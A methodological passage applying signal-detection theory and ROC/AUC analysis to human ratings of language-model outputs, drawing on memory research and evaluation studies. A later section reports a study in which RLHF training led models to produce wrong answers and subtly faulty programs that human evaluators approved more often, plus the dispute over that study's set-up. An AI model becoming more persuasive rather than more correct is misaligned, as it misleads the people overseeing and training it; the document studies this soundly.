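The mixture model explains the same kind of asymmetry by attention. In memory experiments, people attend to some words while studying and not to others. A rater might likewise read some parts of a long program closely and skim the rest. Suppose the rater reads the faulty passage in a share λ of incorrect outputs, and the others look exactly like correct ones. Then H is the same as before and

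F = λ·Φ(−k) + (1 − λ)·H

In this model, even an error that the rater reads properly gives only graded evidence. As d grows, the errors the rater reads become unmistakable, and the curve approaches the found-the-error line with D = λ.

These models are hard to tell apart. The table sets each of them to have an area of 0.70 and gives the false-alarm rate it predicts at four hit rates:

| Model | H = 0.50 | H = 0.70 | H = 0.90 | H = 0.99 |
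|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the error (D = 0.4) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Dual process (D = 0.2, d = 0.45) | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Mixture (λ = 0.5, d = 1.81) | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Unequal variance (slope 1.25) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

With 200 judgments of incorrect outputs, the standard error of F is about 0.035, so all four models look alike up to a hit rate of 0.70. The pure threshold model begins to differ noticeably from the others at 0.90, and the other three can be told apart only when raters approve nearly every correct output. A study without a very lenient cutoff therefore has almost no chance of identifying the right model.

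### The comparison across two kinds of test

In *Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory*, Jang, Wixted and Huber asked which model could describe two tests of the same memories, because the models' curves for a single test are so similar. Thirty-four students studied 280 words for five seconds each. They then rated 140 single words, half of them old, from "certain no" to "certain yes". They also saw another 140 old words, each beside a new one, and rated how sure they were which of the two they had studied.

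Each model predicts how results for single words should carry over to pairs. Under the unequal-variance model, d′ for pairs should be √2 times the d_a for single words. Under the dual-process model, the probability of recollection should stay the same while the familiarity distance grows by a factor of √2. Under the mixture model, the share of attended words should stay the same while both distances grow by a factor of √2.

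Smith and Duncan had earlier fitted the models to each test separately and checked how well the estimates from one test predicted those from the other. Jang and colleagues showed that this method favors simple models whether or not they are true. The equal-variance model performed best by this method, although it failed to fit the single-word ratings of about 40% of the students. The unequal-variance model beat the dual-process model even on artificial data generated from the dual-process model.

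They therefore fitted both tests at once and compared the models by AIC, having checked on simulated data that this method picked out the model behind the data as a whole. They did the same with Smith and Duncan's data. The table shows the share of people for whom each model was best:

| | Smith and Duncan's data (29 people) | New experiment (33 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal variance | 65% | 40% |
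| Dual process | 21% | 24% |
| Mixture | 0% | 12% |
| Equal variance | 14% | 24% |

The unequal-variance model also had the best total AIC in both experiments. Because AIC penalizes the mixture model for its extra parameter, Jang and colleagues also tried a version in which people remember nothing about unattended words, which gives the three asymmetric models the same number of parameters. The unequal-variance model was then best for 69% of people in the older data and 43% in the new.

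In simulations where the unequal-variance model generated everyone's data, it was still the best model for only 62% of simulated people in the older experiment and 70% in the new one. So the observed 69% is about what one would expect if the model were true of everyone, but the observed 43% is well below that. All three models also deviated significantly from the new data. The unequal-variance model is the best single description of these experiments, but some people may have relied on a different process.

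Other results are less favourable to the unequal-variance model. Yonelinas, Dobbins, Szymanski and colleagues (1996), in *Signal Detection, Threshold, and Dual-Process Models of Recognition*, found U-shaped zROCs, which the dual-process model predicts but the unequal-variance model does not. Onyper, Zhang and Howard (2010) got a better fit than either model with one in which recollection can fail completely but varies in strength when it succeeds. That model could suit code review too, since a rater may find a suspicious line without being certain that it is a bug. Earlier work had found systematic misfit only in the dual-process model, but Kellen and Singmann (2016) examined the residuals from 883 individual curves and found it in every candidate model, including unequal variance.

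### Wrong gold labels

A mixture can also come from the answer key. Suppose a share b of the outputs labelled incorrect are really correct, and that raters respond to them like any other correct output. The observed false-alarm rate is then

F_observed = (1 − b)·F + b·H

This is the mixture equation with λ = 1 − b, so no analysis of the ratings can distinguish a wrong label from an error that looks exactly like a correct answer, and someone has to recheck the labels to tell them apart.

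Even a few wrong labels can bend the curve. If raters have equal spreads and a true d′ of 2, but 10% of the "incorrect" outputs are really correct, the measured d′ is 1.12, 1.47, 1.75 and 1.88 at cutoffs where H is 0.16, 0.50, 0.84 and 0.98. Measured d′ falls most at strict cutoffs, where true false alarms are rare and mislabelled outputs make up most of the apparent ones. A line through the strictest and most lenient of these points has a slope of 1.34, so a researcher could easily conclude that evidence varies more for incorrect outputs.

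If 10% of the outputs labelled correct are actually wrong, the slope is about 0.75 instead. Unit tests can cause this mislabelling, because a faulty program may pass them all. If a rater spots the fault and rejects the program, that correct judgement is scored as a miss.

If a is the share of wrong labels among outputs labelled correct and b is the share among those labelled faulty, mislabelling multiplies both H − F and the area's distance from 0.5 by 1 − a − b. With a and b both at 0.05, a perfect rater would have an area of 0.95, and a rater with a true area of 0.80 would appear to have 0.77. A careful recheck of a random sample can estimate a and b, and dividing both quantities by 1 − a − b undoes the shrinkage. But this correction assumes that raters find mislabelled outputs no harder than others in their true class. Faults that unit tests miss are probably subtle enough that many raters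 miss them too, in which case dividing would overcorrect.

### Signs to look for in a rating study

Once the labels are sound, three kinds of evidence help to choose between the models:

| Model | Yes/no curve across base rates or payoffs | zROC from ratings | Ratings of missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the error | Straight, with H reaching 1 before F does | Steeper as raters become more lenient, unless certain raters avoid the end of the scale | Same for conspicuous and subtle errors |
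| Dual process | Bent, with H reaching 1 before F does | Steeper as raters become more lenient, but less sharply | Same only if conspicuousness leaves the hunches unchanged |
| Mixture | Bent | Nearly straight or slightly wavy | Lower for conspicuous errors |
| Unequal variance | Bent | Straight | Lower for conspicuous errors |

The direction of the zROC's bend can also reveal bad labels. The overall slope rises above 1 both when raters find decisive errors and when correct outputs are mislabelled as incorrect. But decisive errors make the zROC steeper towards the lenient end, whereas in the mislabelling example the slope falls from about 1.5 between the two strictest cutoffs to 1.15 between the two most lenient.

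Raters of code and proofs can point to the error, which gives researchers evidence that memory experiments rarely offer. A researcher could ask for a confidence rating first and then for the line that contains the fault. The share of incorrect outputs in which raters locate the real fault directly estimates D. With those outputs set aside, the researcher can test whether the ratings still separate the remaining incorrect outputs from the correct ones. If raters either find the error or know nothing, the area under the ROC curve for this comparison should be close to 0.50. In the dual-process example it would be about 0.63. An area clearly above 0.50 would rule out the pure threshold model but would not show which of the other three models is right.

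## What the area under the curve measures and where it misleads

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is defined for a curve of any shape, so a researcher can report it without deciding whether raters weigh graded evidence or simply find the error or miss it. Some researchers prefer it to d′ for this reason. *EGEFACE*, which introduces a test of memory for faces, uses AUC as its main measure on the grounds that it needs no model assumptions. This holds for the area under the complete curve, but raters supply only a few points on that curve, and estimating the area from those points requires assumptions.

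### The chance of ranking a pair correctly

If no two outputs seem equally correct, the area under the curve is the probability that a random correct output seems more correct than a random incorrect one. As the criterion falls, the rater approves the n incorrect outputs one at a time, starting with the most convincing. Each newly approved error moves the curve right by 1/n and adds a strip of that width to the area. The strip's height is the hit rate at that criterion, which is the share of correct outputs that seem more correct than that error. Adding up the strips averages this share over all the errors, which gives the probability for a random pair.

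Ratings produce ties, so several outputs cross the cutoff together. When the cutoff in Condition A drops from 6 to 5, the raters approve another 10.4% of the incorrect outputs and another 18.4% of the correct ones. A straight line between the two points turns the strip into a trapezoid with a width of 0.104 and an average height of (0.316 + 0.500)/2 = 0.408. That height is the 0.316 of correct outputs with a higher rating plus half of the 0.184 with the same rating. Joining the points with straight lines thus amounts to counting each tied pair as half:

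AUC = P(correct output rated higher) + ½ · P(same rating)

Half credit for a tie is sensible because the true order of tied outputs is unknown. *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality* (2020) explains that each possible order would give a different area, and that half credit gives the area midway between the best and the worst.

For Condition A, the sum looks like this:

| Rating | Share of correct outputs | Incorrect outputs rated lower, plus half of those tied | Product |
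|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.316 | 0.973 | 0.307 |
| 5 | 0.184 | 0.893 | 0.164 |
| 4 | 0.155 | 0.766 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.155 | 0.576 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.336 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.106 | 0.008 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.726 |

The AUC can also be computed from the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two groups by rank. The test statistic, U, is the number of pairs, one from each group, in which the member of one group outranks the member of the other, with ties counting half. Dividing U by the total number of pairs gives the AUC, a result that *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) credits to a 1982 paper by Hanley and McNeil. The Gini coefficient, 2·AUC − 1, rescales the AUC so that guessing scores 0.

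The usual p-value for U assumes that correct and incorrect outputs have identical distributions of ratings. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) points out that this is a stronger assumption than an AUC of 0.5. If correct outputs had the same average evidence strength as incorrect ones but a wider spread, the AUC would be 0.5 even though the distributions differed. The usual variance formula would then be wrong, and the p-value could be wrong too.

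### Giving ties no credit

Some formulas for AUC assume continuous scores and go wrong on a rating scale. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, which deals with credit ratings, separates the "continuous" formula from the area under straight lines for this reason. The simplest mistake is to count only the pairs in which the correct output has the higher rating. Take ten outputs on a three-point scale:

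| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 incorrect outputs | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 correct outputs | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Of the 25 pairs, the correct output has the higher rating in 12 and the lower rating in 5, and the other 8 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (12 + 4)/25 = 0.64. Without credit for ties, it would be 12/25 = 0.48, which looks worse than guessing even though the raters ranked more than twice as many pairs correctly as incorrectly.

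A coarser scale produces more ties and a larger error. In Condition A, 14% of pairs are ties, so giving them no credit lowers the area from 0.726 to 0.656. If the same raters had given only yes/no verdicts, approving whatever they now rate 4 or higher, 44% of pairs would be ties and the area without credit for ties would be 0.45. A researcher comparing a study that used a six-point scale with one that used a slider should check how the software treats ties before interpreting any difference.

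### Gaps under the straight lines

Giving ties half credit makes the arithmetic consistent, but it doesn't recover the curve between the points. An ROC curve from normal distributions lies above the straight lines joining the points for most of its length, and the trapezoidal area leaves out the space between the curve and those lines. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics*, a paper on predicting where species live, notes that the trapezoidal estimate of the underlying area is unbiased when there are no ties, but a six-point scale always produces many.

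The alternative is A_z, the area under the fitted normal-model curve. Take a random correct output and a random incorrect one. The difference between their evidence strengths is normal with mean m and variance 1 + σ², so the chance that it is positive is

A_z = Φ(m/√(1 + σ²)) = Φ(d_a/√2)

A researcher can also compute the area, A_z, directly from the zROC as Φ(intercept/√(1 + s²)), where s is the slope. *Forgetting in visual working memory* uses this form. Condition A's intercept and slope are both 0.80, so its A_z is Φ(0.625) = 0.734. A_z is the same for Condition B, where the raters had identical evidence but lower criteria.

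The trapezoidal area is 0.726 in Condition A and 0.708 in Condition B, so leniency alone lowers it by 0.018. The area under the equal-variance curve through the middle cutoff, Φ(d′/√2), falls from 0.74 to 0.70. The trapezoidal area is thus still affected by the leniency shift, but only about half as much as d′ is.

Nearly all of Condition B's shortfall comes from the strict end of the curve. Its strictest point is at F = 0.212 and H = 0.564, and the straight line from the origin to that point accounts for 0.024 of the total shortfall of 0.026. Condition A's strictest point is at F = 0.055, so the shortfall there is only 0.003.

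An extra rating at the top would close most of the gap. If Condition B's raters had split their 6s into "nearly certain" and "certain", with the new cutoff at Condition A's strictest criterion, the trapezoidal area would have risen from 0.708 to 0.726, the same as in Condition A. A 100-point scale should help in the same way, unless raters answer "100%" for everything they now rate 6, which would leave the gap unchanged.

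Similarly, *Measures and Limits of Models of Fixation Selection* points out that, for models that predict where people look, AUC is free of arbitrary choices in theory but in practice depends on the researcher's choice of thresholds and method of computing the area. Its advice to use every distinct value as a threshold also applies to percentage ratings, because grouping them into a few bands first discards points on the curve.

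Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, tested whether these gaps are large enough to produce false findings. They simulated 1,962 combinations of settings, all with a six-point scale and, as in the earlier simulations of d′, two conditions that differed only in the criteria. When the criteria moved by 0.7 standard deviations, the trapezoidal area showed a spurious difference in more than 5% of experiments at every sample size. With 100 people and 256 trials per condition, it showed one in nearly all experiments, regardless of where the criteria were placed or which model generated the evidence. A shift of 0.5 was still enough in many settings.

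The direction of this result should carry over to raters of model outputs, but the rates probably won't. Levi and colleagues gave each simulated person the same evidence values in both conditions, so most of the random variation cancelled out and the t test could detect a very small bias. Raters who judge two versions of a language model usually see different outputs, so the comparison is much noisier. The drop of 0.018 between Conditions A and B is only a little more than one standard error with 1,000 independently judged outputs of each kind per condition, and more than two with 4,000.

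A_z avoids the gaps but depends on the normal model. It rises and falls with d_a, so it should fail where d_a does. In the same simulations, when 56% of old words triggered all-or-none recollection, d_a showed a spurious difference in about 16% of experiments with 100 people. Raters who find a decisive error in a large share of incorrect outputs could cause a similar problem, because their zROC isn't straight either.

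### The AUC of a yes/no verdict

Software will compute an AUC from yes/no verdicts without complaint. There is then only one point between the corners, and the area consists of a triangle on the left and a trapezoid on the right:

AUC = ½·F·H + ½·(1 − F)·(1 + H) = (1 + H − F)/2

An area under the curve computed from a single hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) equals balanced accuracy, which falls from 0.67 in Condition A to 0.62 in Condition B. This drop is three times as large as the drop in the trapezoidal area from all six ratings, and it has the same cause as the drop in H − F. Reporting balanced accuracy as an AUC therefore brings back the problem that researchers use AUC to avoid.

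Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, warns that an AUC from a single threshold can mislead because it depends on how the analyst fills in the rest of the curve. Condition A's middle point gives an AUC of 0.67 with straight lines, 0.73 with a normal curve with a slope of 0.8, and 0.74 with an equal-variance curve. The verdicts provide no evidence for one of these figures over the others.

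The straight lines are correct for a rater who finds a decisive error in 40% of incorrect outputs and approves everything else. The formula gives this rater's true area, 0.70. But if the same rater also rejects half of the outputs in which they found no error, the formula gives only 0.60, although the true area is still 0.70.

Papers don't always make clear which kind of AUC they report. When a paper gives both the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, readers can check whether the AUC equals (1 + H − F)/2. If it matches to the last decimal place, it almost certainly comes from a single yes/no cut.

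### Curves that cross

Even a perfectly estimated area can hide a difference that matters. Compare two groups of raters. One has Condition A's distributions, with a spread of 1 for incorrect outputs, a spread of 1.25 for correct ones and a distance of 1 between the means. The other has spreads of 1.6 and 1.25 and a distance of 1.268. The zROC slopes are 0.8 and 1.28, so call them the shallow and the steep group. Both have an A_z of 0.734, but they approve different shares of correct outputs at most false-alarm rates:

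| False-alarm rate | Hit rate, shallow group | Hit rate, steep group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about one third. A developer who can tolerate approving only 10% of errors would much prefer the shallow group, which would approve 41% of the correct outputs, compared with 27% for the steep group. If raters approve half of all errors, the steep group approves more of the correct outputs.

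A larger area doesn't guarantee better performance at a low false-alarm rate either. Increasing the steep group's distance to 1.45 raises its A_z to 0.76, but at 10% false alarms it still approves only 32% of correct outputs. A researcher who ranked the groups by area would choose the wrong one for work that requires few false alarms.

The curves from before and after training could plausibly cross, because training can change the mix of errors as well as their average persuasiveness. Removing glaring errors, for example, lowers the slope. The area under the curve could then stay about the same while the hit rate at a strict criterion changes, or the two could change in opposite directions. Plotting both curves takes little effort and shows whether they cross.

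### Partial area

When only some false-alarm rates matter, a researcher can compute the area over that range alone. Dividing this partial area by the width of the range gives the average hit rate within it, which is easier to interpret. For the shallow and steep groups, the averages are:

| Range of false-alarm rates | Shallow group | Steep group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 0 to 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
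| 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Depending on the range, the shallow group is twice as good, slightly better, slightly worse or the same. Someone who chose the range after seeing the curves could support almost any conclusion, so researchers should choose it beforehand, based on how developers will use the ratings. That choice may be hard. A range from 0 to 0.10 suits a developer who wants to keep errors out of a training set, but the raters studied by Wen and colleagues approved between 41% and 65% of wrong answers, so a range from 0.40 to 0.70 better matches their behavior.

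In *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, Baker, Bosch and colleagues recommend the partial area under the curve even to researchers who care about a single threshold. They argue that real data drift, so a model that performs well around that threshold is safer than one known to perform well only at the threshold itself. Raters' criteria drift too, so the argument applies at least as well to them.

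Gaps between observed points distort partial area much more than full area. Condition A has one observed point with a false-alarm rate below 0.10, and Condition B has none. When straight lines connect the points, the area from 0 to 0.10 is 0.025 in Condition A and 0.013 in Condition B, even though both sets of ratings come from the same curve, whose true partial area is 0.028. Leniency alone cuts the estimate nearly in half, but it lowers the full trapezoidal area by less than 3%. The fitted normal curve gives 0.028 for both conditions. In Condition B, however, that figure is extrapolated entirely from points at more lenient criteria.

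### Averaging over criteria that nobody uses

The full area is the hit rate averaged equally over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1. For the shallow group, false-alarm rates above 0.50 contribute 0.45 of the total area of 0.73. Much of the area therefore describes performance that few developers would want to rely on, because raters at those rates approve most errors.

The statistician David Hand made a deeper objection in 2009, calling AUC fundamentally incoherent as a summary of classifier performance. Suppose a developer knows how harmful each kind of mistake is and chooses the criterion that minimizes total harm. If correct and incorrect outputs are equally common, a false-alarm rate of 0.10 is best for the shallow group when approving an error is 1.8 times as harmful as rejecting a correct output, and for the steep group when it is 2.4 times as harmful. Giving every false-alarm rate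 equal weight therefore weights these harm ratios differently for the two groups, even though the relative harm of the mistakes depends on how the developer will use the ratings and not on who the raters are. Hand proposed the H-measure, which weights the ratios in the same way for every classifier.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri reply in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that the incoherence comes from assuming an optimal criterion for every set of costs. If the criterion is instead the score of a randomly chosen item, regardless of the costs, the average loss is a linear function of AUC with the same weights for every classifier. Human raters probably fall between these assumptions, because they usually adjust their criterion too little when payoffs change. Hand's objection therefore applies less to them than to a program whose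 operator can set any criterion.

AUC is also relatively robust to noise. *An Empirical Evaluation of Ranking Measures With Respect to Robustness to Noise* (Berrar, 2014) added different kinds and amounts of noise to synthetic and real data and found that AUC was the most robust overall of five measures, including the H-measure. This robustness is useful when there are few ratings, but it does not prevent bias. The trapezoidal area can be very stable under noise and still change with the placement of the ratings.

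### What the area leaves out

Like the curve itself, AUC does not measure calibration. It also does not depend on where raters draw the line between approval and rejection. AUC is designed this way to measure sensitivity, but this makes it a poor guide to the quality of the approvals. Conditions A and B have the same A_z, yet raters approve 31% of errors in Condition A and 62% in Condition B. A developer who trains a model on those approvals would reward twice as large a share of its errors in Condition B.

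*The Misuse of AUC*, a 2023 paper by Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues on models that predict outcomes such as reoffending, criticized the measure on related grounds, including that it can hide policy choices behind a technical figure. Baker and colleagues wrote their paper in reply. They concede that AUC weights all thresholds equally and does not measure calibration, and they reject any universal standard for a good value, such as 0.7. But they point out that accuracy doesn't measure calibration either, and that other common metrics are poor guides when used alone. They recommend keeping AUC and reporting other measures beside it.

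Baker and colleagues' strongest argument for AUC is that, unlike accuracy, it does not depend on base rates, which is a considerable advantage when training makes a model right more often. They conclude from this that AUC values can be safely compared across data sets, but that claim is too strong for human ratings. Predictive models usually produce finely graded scores, so the gaps under their curves are tiny. The gaps may not be tiny when raters use six categories and apply different criteria in each condition.

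The comparison also assumes that the errors are equally hard to spot. The area for a mixture of errors is the weighted average of the areas for each kind. In the earlier model, half the errors were subtle, with an area of 0.64, and half were glaring, with an area of 0.92. The area for the mixture is therefore 0.78, and it drops to 0.64 if training removes the glaring errors. A researcher who can classify the errors can remove this effect by computing an area for each kind and averaging them with the same weights before and after training. This method doesn't assume that evidence strength is normally distributed.

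## What graded judgments of language model outputs have shown so far

Several studies have asked people how confident they are that a language model's output is correct, but researchers have usually reduced the ratings to approval rates or a single area under the ROC curve. Few if any published studies seem to have fitted the unequal-variance model to such ratings. The typical zROC slope for these raters is therefore unknown, and the existing studies give only partial answers about their sensitivity and leniency.

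### Ratings before and after training on human feedback

The experiment by Wen and colleagues, cited earlier for its false-alarm rates, was a rating study. Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork judged answers to reading questions. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs; they had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Everyone chose one of five confidence levels: 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Wen and colleagues counted only ratings above 50% as approval, so a rating of 50% ("unsure") counted as rejection.

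The three comparisons used different sources of reward. Two involved sets of answers to reading questions. The reward model for one set was trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar questions, and the reward model for the other was trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. The third involved a programming model that was rewarded for passing the two simplest unit tests for each problem.

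| | False-alarm rate | Share of judgments that were wrong | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The false-alarm rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so changes in which questions the model could answer did not affect them. The sampling plan implies about 100 such questions per comparison. If the judgments were independent, the standard error of each rise is about 7 points, and the rises are 2.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

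Lower effort is an unlikely explanation for the higher error rate. People used the full three minutes to read answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the evaluators in the three comparisons, so a few gullible people did not produce the result. Wen and colleagues had dropped candidates who did badly in a practice phase, including some who blindly agreed with the model, so less carefully chosen raters might do worse.

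### What the error rates imply about hits

Wen and colleagues give no hit rates, but the other figures in the table allow a rough estimate of how they changed. Approving one more correct output adds one approval and removes one mistake. Approving one more incorrect output adds one of each. If the share of correct outputs stays the same, then

change in hit rate = (change in approval rate − change in error rate) / (2 × share of correct outputs)

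With the task-specific reward, the hit rate for reading answers fell by about 10 points if half the answers were correct ((6.0 − 15.6)/(2 × 0.5) = −9.6). With the general reward, it rose by about 2 points. For programs, the hit rate hardly changed, whatever share of them was correct.

A leniency shift cannot explain this pattern. Under the equal-variance model, a shift large enough to produce the extra false alarms would have raised the hit rates by roughly 15 to 20 points. The estimated changes in hit rate have standard errors of at least 6 points, so the fall of 10 points could be chance, but all three changes are well short of the rise expected from a leniency shift. They look more like those in the "more convincing errors" example in the first section.

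The estimates assume that training left correctness unchanged. Wen and colleagues report that it barely increased, and a change of two or three points would make little difference to the estimates. The difference in question coverage is a larger concern. The approval and error rates cover all questions, reweighted to match the full data set, while the false-alarm rates cover only a subset. The same calculation gives a rise in false alarms of about 22 points for the task-specific reward and 17 for the general one, but the reported rise is 24 points for each. Publishing the hit rates would resolve the uncertainty.

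The programming results are also relevant to threshold models. Faulty programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. A failed test is nearly decisive evidence of a fault, because a correct program should never fail a valid test. If raters either found such evidence or guessed, and their hit rate stayed the same, the share of faults they missed rose by about 60% (0.479/0.296 = 1.62).

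### Why the confidence labels do not yet give a curve

Five rating levels would give four ROC points for each model. But the confidence figure in the paper covers only incorrect outputs, so it gives the false-alarm rate at each cutoff but not the hit rate. *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the description released with the programming model, does not mention rating data. Anyone who obtained the individual ratings of correct outputs could calculate the hit rates and plot the curve. With about 100 outputs of each kind, the slope would still be uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction.

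The payment scheme is another complication. Reading evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 otherwise, whatever their confidence. Programming evaluators earned these amounts:

| Answer | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure (50%) | $2 | $2 |

In Wen and colleagues' study, a programming evaluator who thinks a verdict is right with probability p can expect 1 + 8p dollars for claiming full confidence and 2 + 2p for claiming 75%. Even when p is 0.5, full confidence pays $5 on average, compared with $3 for 75% and $2 for "unsure". An evaluator who cared only about money would therefore never use the middle of the scale. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged the 50% answer, and they warn readers not to treat the labels as true probabilities.

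An ROC curve needs only the order of the ratings, so it can still be used despite that warning. The evaluators also ignored the incentive to some extent. After training, the additional approvals of faulty programs came mainly at 75% confidence, although 100% would have paid more on average. Wen and colleagues suggest that the evaluators knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. For reading answers, where confidence did not affect pay, more of the wrong answers received 100% confidence.

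### The dispute over how the models were trained

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the training set-up caused much of the effect. In the reading task, the reward model was not given the story behind each question. The language model was given only the story's opening, which GPT-4o judged too short to settle the answer in 86 to 88% of cases. Training under these conditions can make a model's answers more convincing but not more accurate. In the programming task, the software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

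With the general reward model, Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy did not. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward no longer rose as accuracy fell. The missing text explains why the model could not learn the task, but it may not be the only cause of the original result.

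Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward model were deliberate, meant to imitate human judges who have no time to check a long text. They said that they never prompted the language model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so, and that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software. Their control experiment gives some support to the idea that flawed rewards matter, because false alarms rose much less when they rewarded the model for true correctness instead.

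The critics have the stronger case on realism. A hurried person can still check a quotation against the story, as the evaluators in this study could, but a reward model that never sees the story cannot. However, Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, and their objections concern how the outputs were produced. The ratings are still evidence of how well people judged those outputs, though they are weaker evidence of how people would judge a model trained in a more typical way.

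### Confidence in answers to exam and trivia questions

A larger set of ratings comes from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people questions with a language model's answer and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. Each person rated 40 answers, which makes about 12,000 ratings in all. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the model's ordinary explanations. Steyvers and colleagues computed an area under the curve for each person and averaged them:

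| Answers | People's AUC | AUC of the model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.592 | 0.781 |

The model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen answer or, for trivia, to the statement that its answer was true. Under the normal model, people's areas under the ROC curve correspond to a d_a between 0.3 and 0.4, compared with 0.9 to 1.1 for the language models' confidence. Part of this gap may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly, which probably makes that confidence a better guide to whether an answer is correct than it would be on a typical exam.

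These people also had little knowledge of their own. When they answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's explanation, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. An area of 0.59 is plausible for such raters, but it is weak evidence of how well programmers who can run tests would do.

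A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations independently of whether the answer was right. Long explanations raised confidence more than short ones, which raised it more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The average area under the curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence that the two did not differ. Extra length therefore produced close to a pure leniency shift, although sensitivity was already so low that it had little room to fall.

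The wording of an explanation could shift people's criterion, and it could also give them evidence they otherwise lacked if it matched the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues selected the ratings in which an explanation's stated confidence happened to match the model's own. For all three models, the areas under people's ROC curves were higher in these ratings than with ordinary explanations.

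The formula printed in the paper gives no credit for ties. If the analysis followed it literally, the areas reported for human raters are too low, since people tend to answer in round numbers, which produces ties. If 10% of pairs were tied, giving ties half credit would raise a reported area of 0.59 to 0.64. The true advantage of bare statements over long explanations could in that case also be larger than 0.03, because bare statements came in only three wordings and so probably received more tied ratings. However, many software packages give ties half credit, so the printed formula may be incomplete.

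Steyvers and colleagues have made their data and code public, so other researchers can check how the code treats ties. Researchers could also use the data to make a first estimate of the slope for people judging model outputs, but they would need a hierarchical model because there are only forty ratings per person.

### Ratings of a puzzle partner's moves

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, collected both a rating and a decision from each participant, as the mammogram study did. They showed 210 participants recordings of a puzzle in which a person tells an AI system which piece to place but cannot see the pieces it chooses from. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the system had picked the intended piece, and said how they would respond.

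With the system's ordinary messages, the area under the ROC curve was 0.50, meaning people could not tell right placements from wrong ones. They were also lenient, accepting 78% of wrong placements. The system often repeated the person's own vague description, so the messages contained almost no evidence to judge.

In another condition, Poelitz and colleagues added a precise description of the chosen piece and, on incorrect turns, an expression of doubt. People then accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of correct ones, a d′ of about 1.0. The researchers knew which placements were wrong when they inserted the doubts, so this result shows how people respond to accurate warnings. When the doubts were instead based on the system's own uncertainty, which predicted its errors poorly (an area under the ROC curve of about 0.55), people deferred to them but did not make better decisions.

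People can be least accurate when they are most confident. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants saw pairs of texts, chose the one written by AI and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The group that received no feedback did worst at level 7, scoring below chance, while the group that received feedback was usually right at high confidence. The task concerned authorship rather than correctness, but a similar pattern in people who rate outputs would put the strictest ROC point below the diagonal, which is impossible for an equal-variance curve with positive sensitivity. Feedback during practice could therefore change the shape of the curve as well as the average accuracy.

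### Language models as the observers

The unequal-variance model has been easier to apply to language models than to the people who judge them. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three small open models answer 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Cacioli measured the evidence strength for each of the 168,000 answers as the average log-probability that the model gave to the pieces of text in its own answer, then divided this measure into 20 bins to form a 20-point confidence scale.

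In Cacioli's study, the zROC slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, ranging from 0.52 to 0.84. Slopes were lower in the two models trained to follow instructions. Allowing unequal spreads improved both AIC and BIC every time. Answer probability therefore seemed to vary more for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

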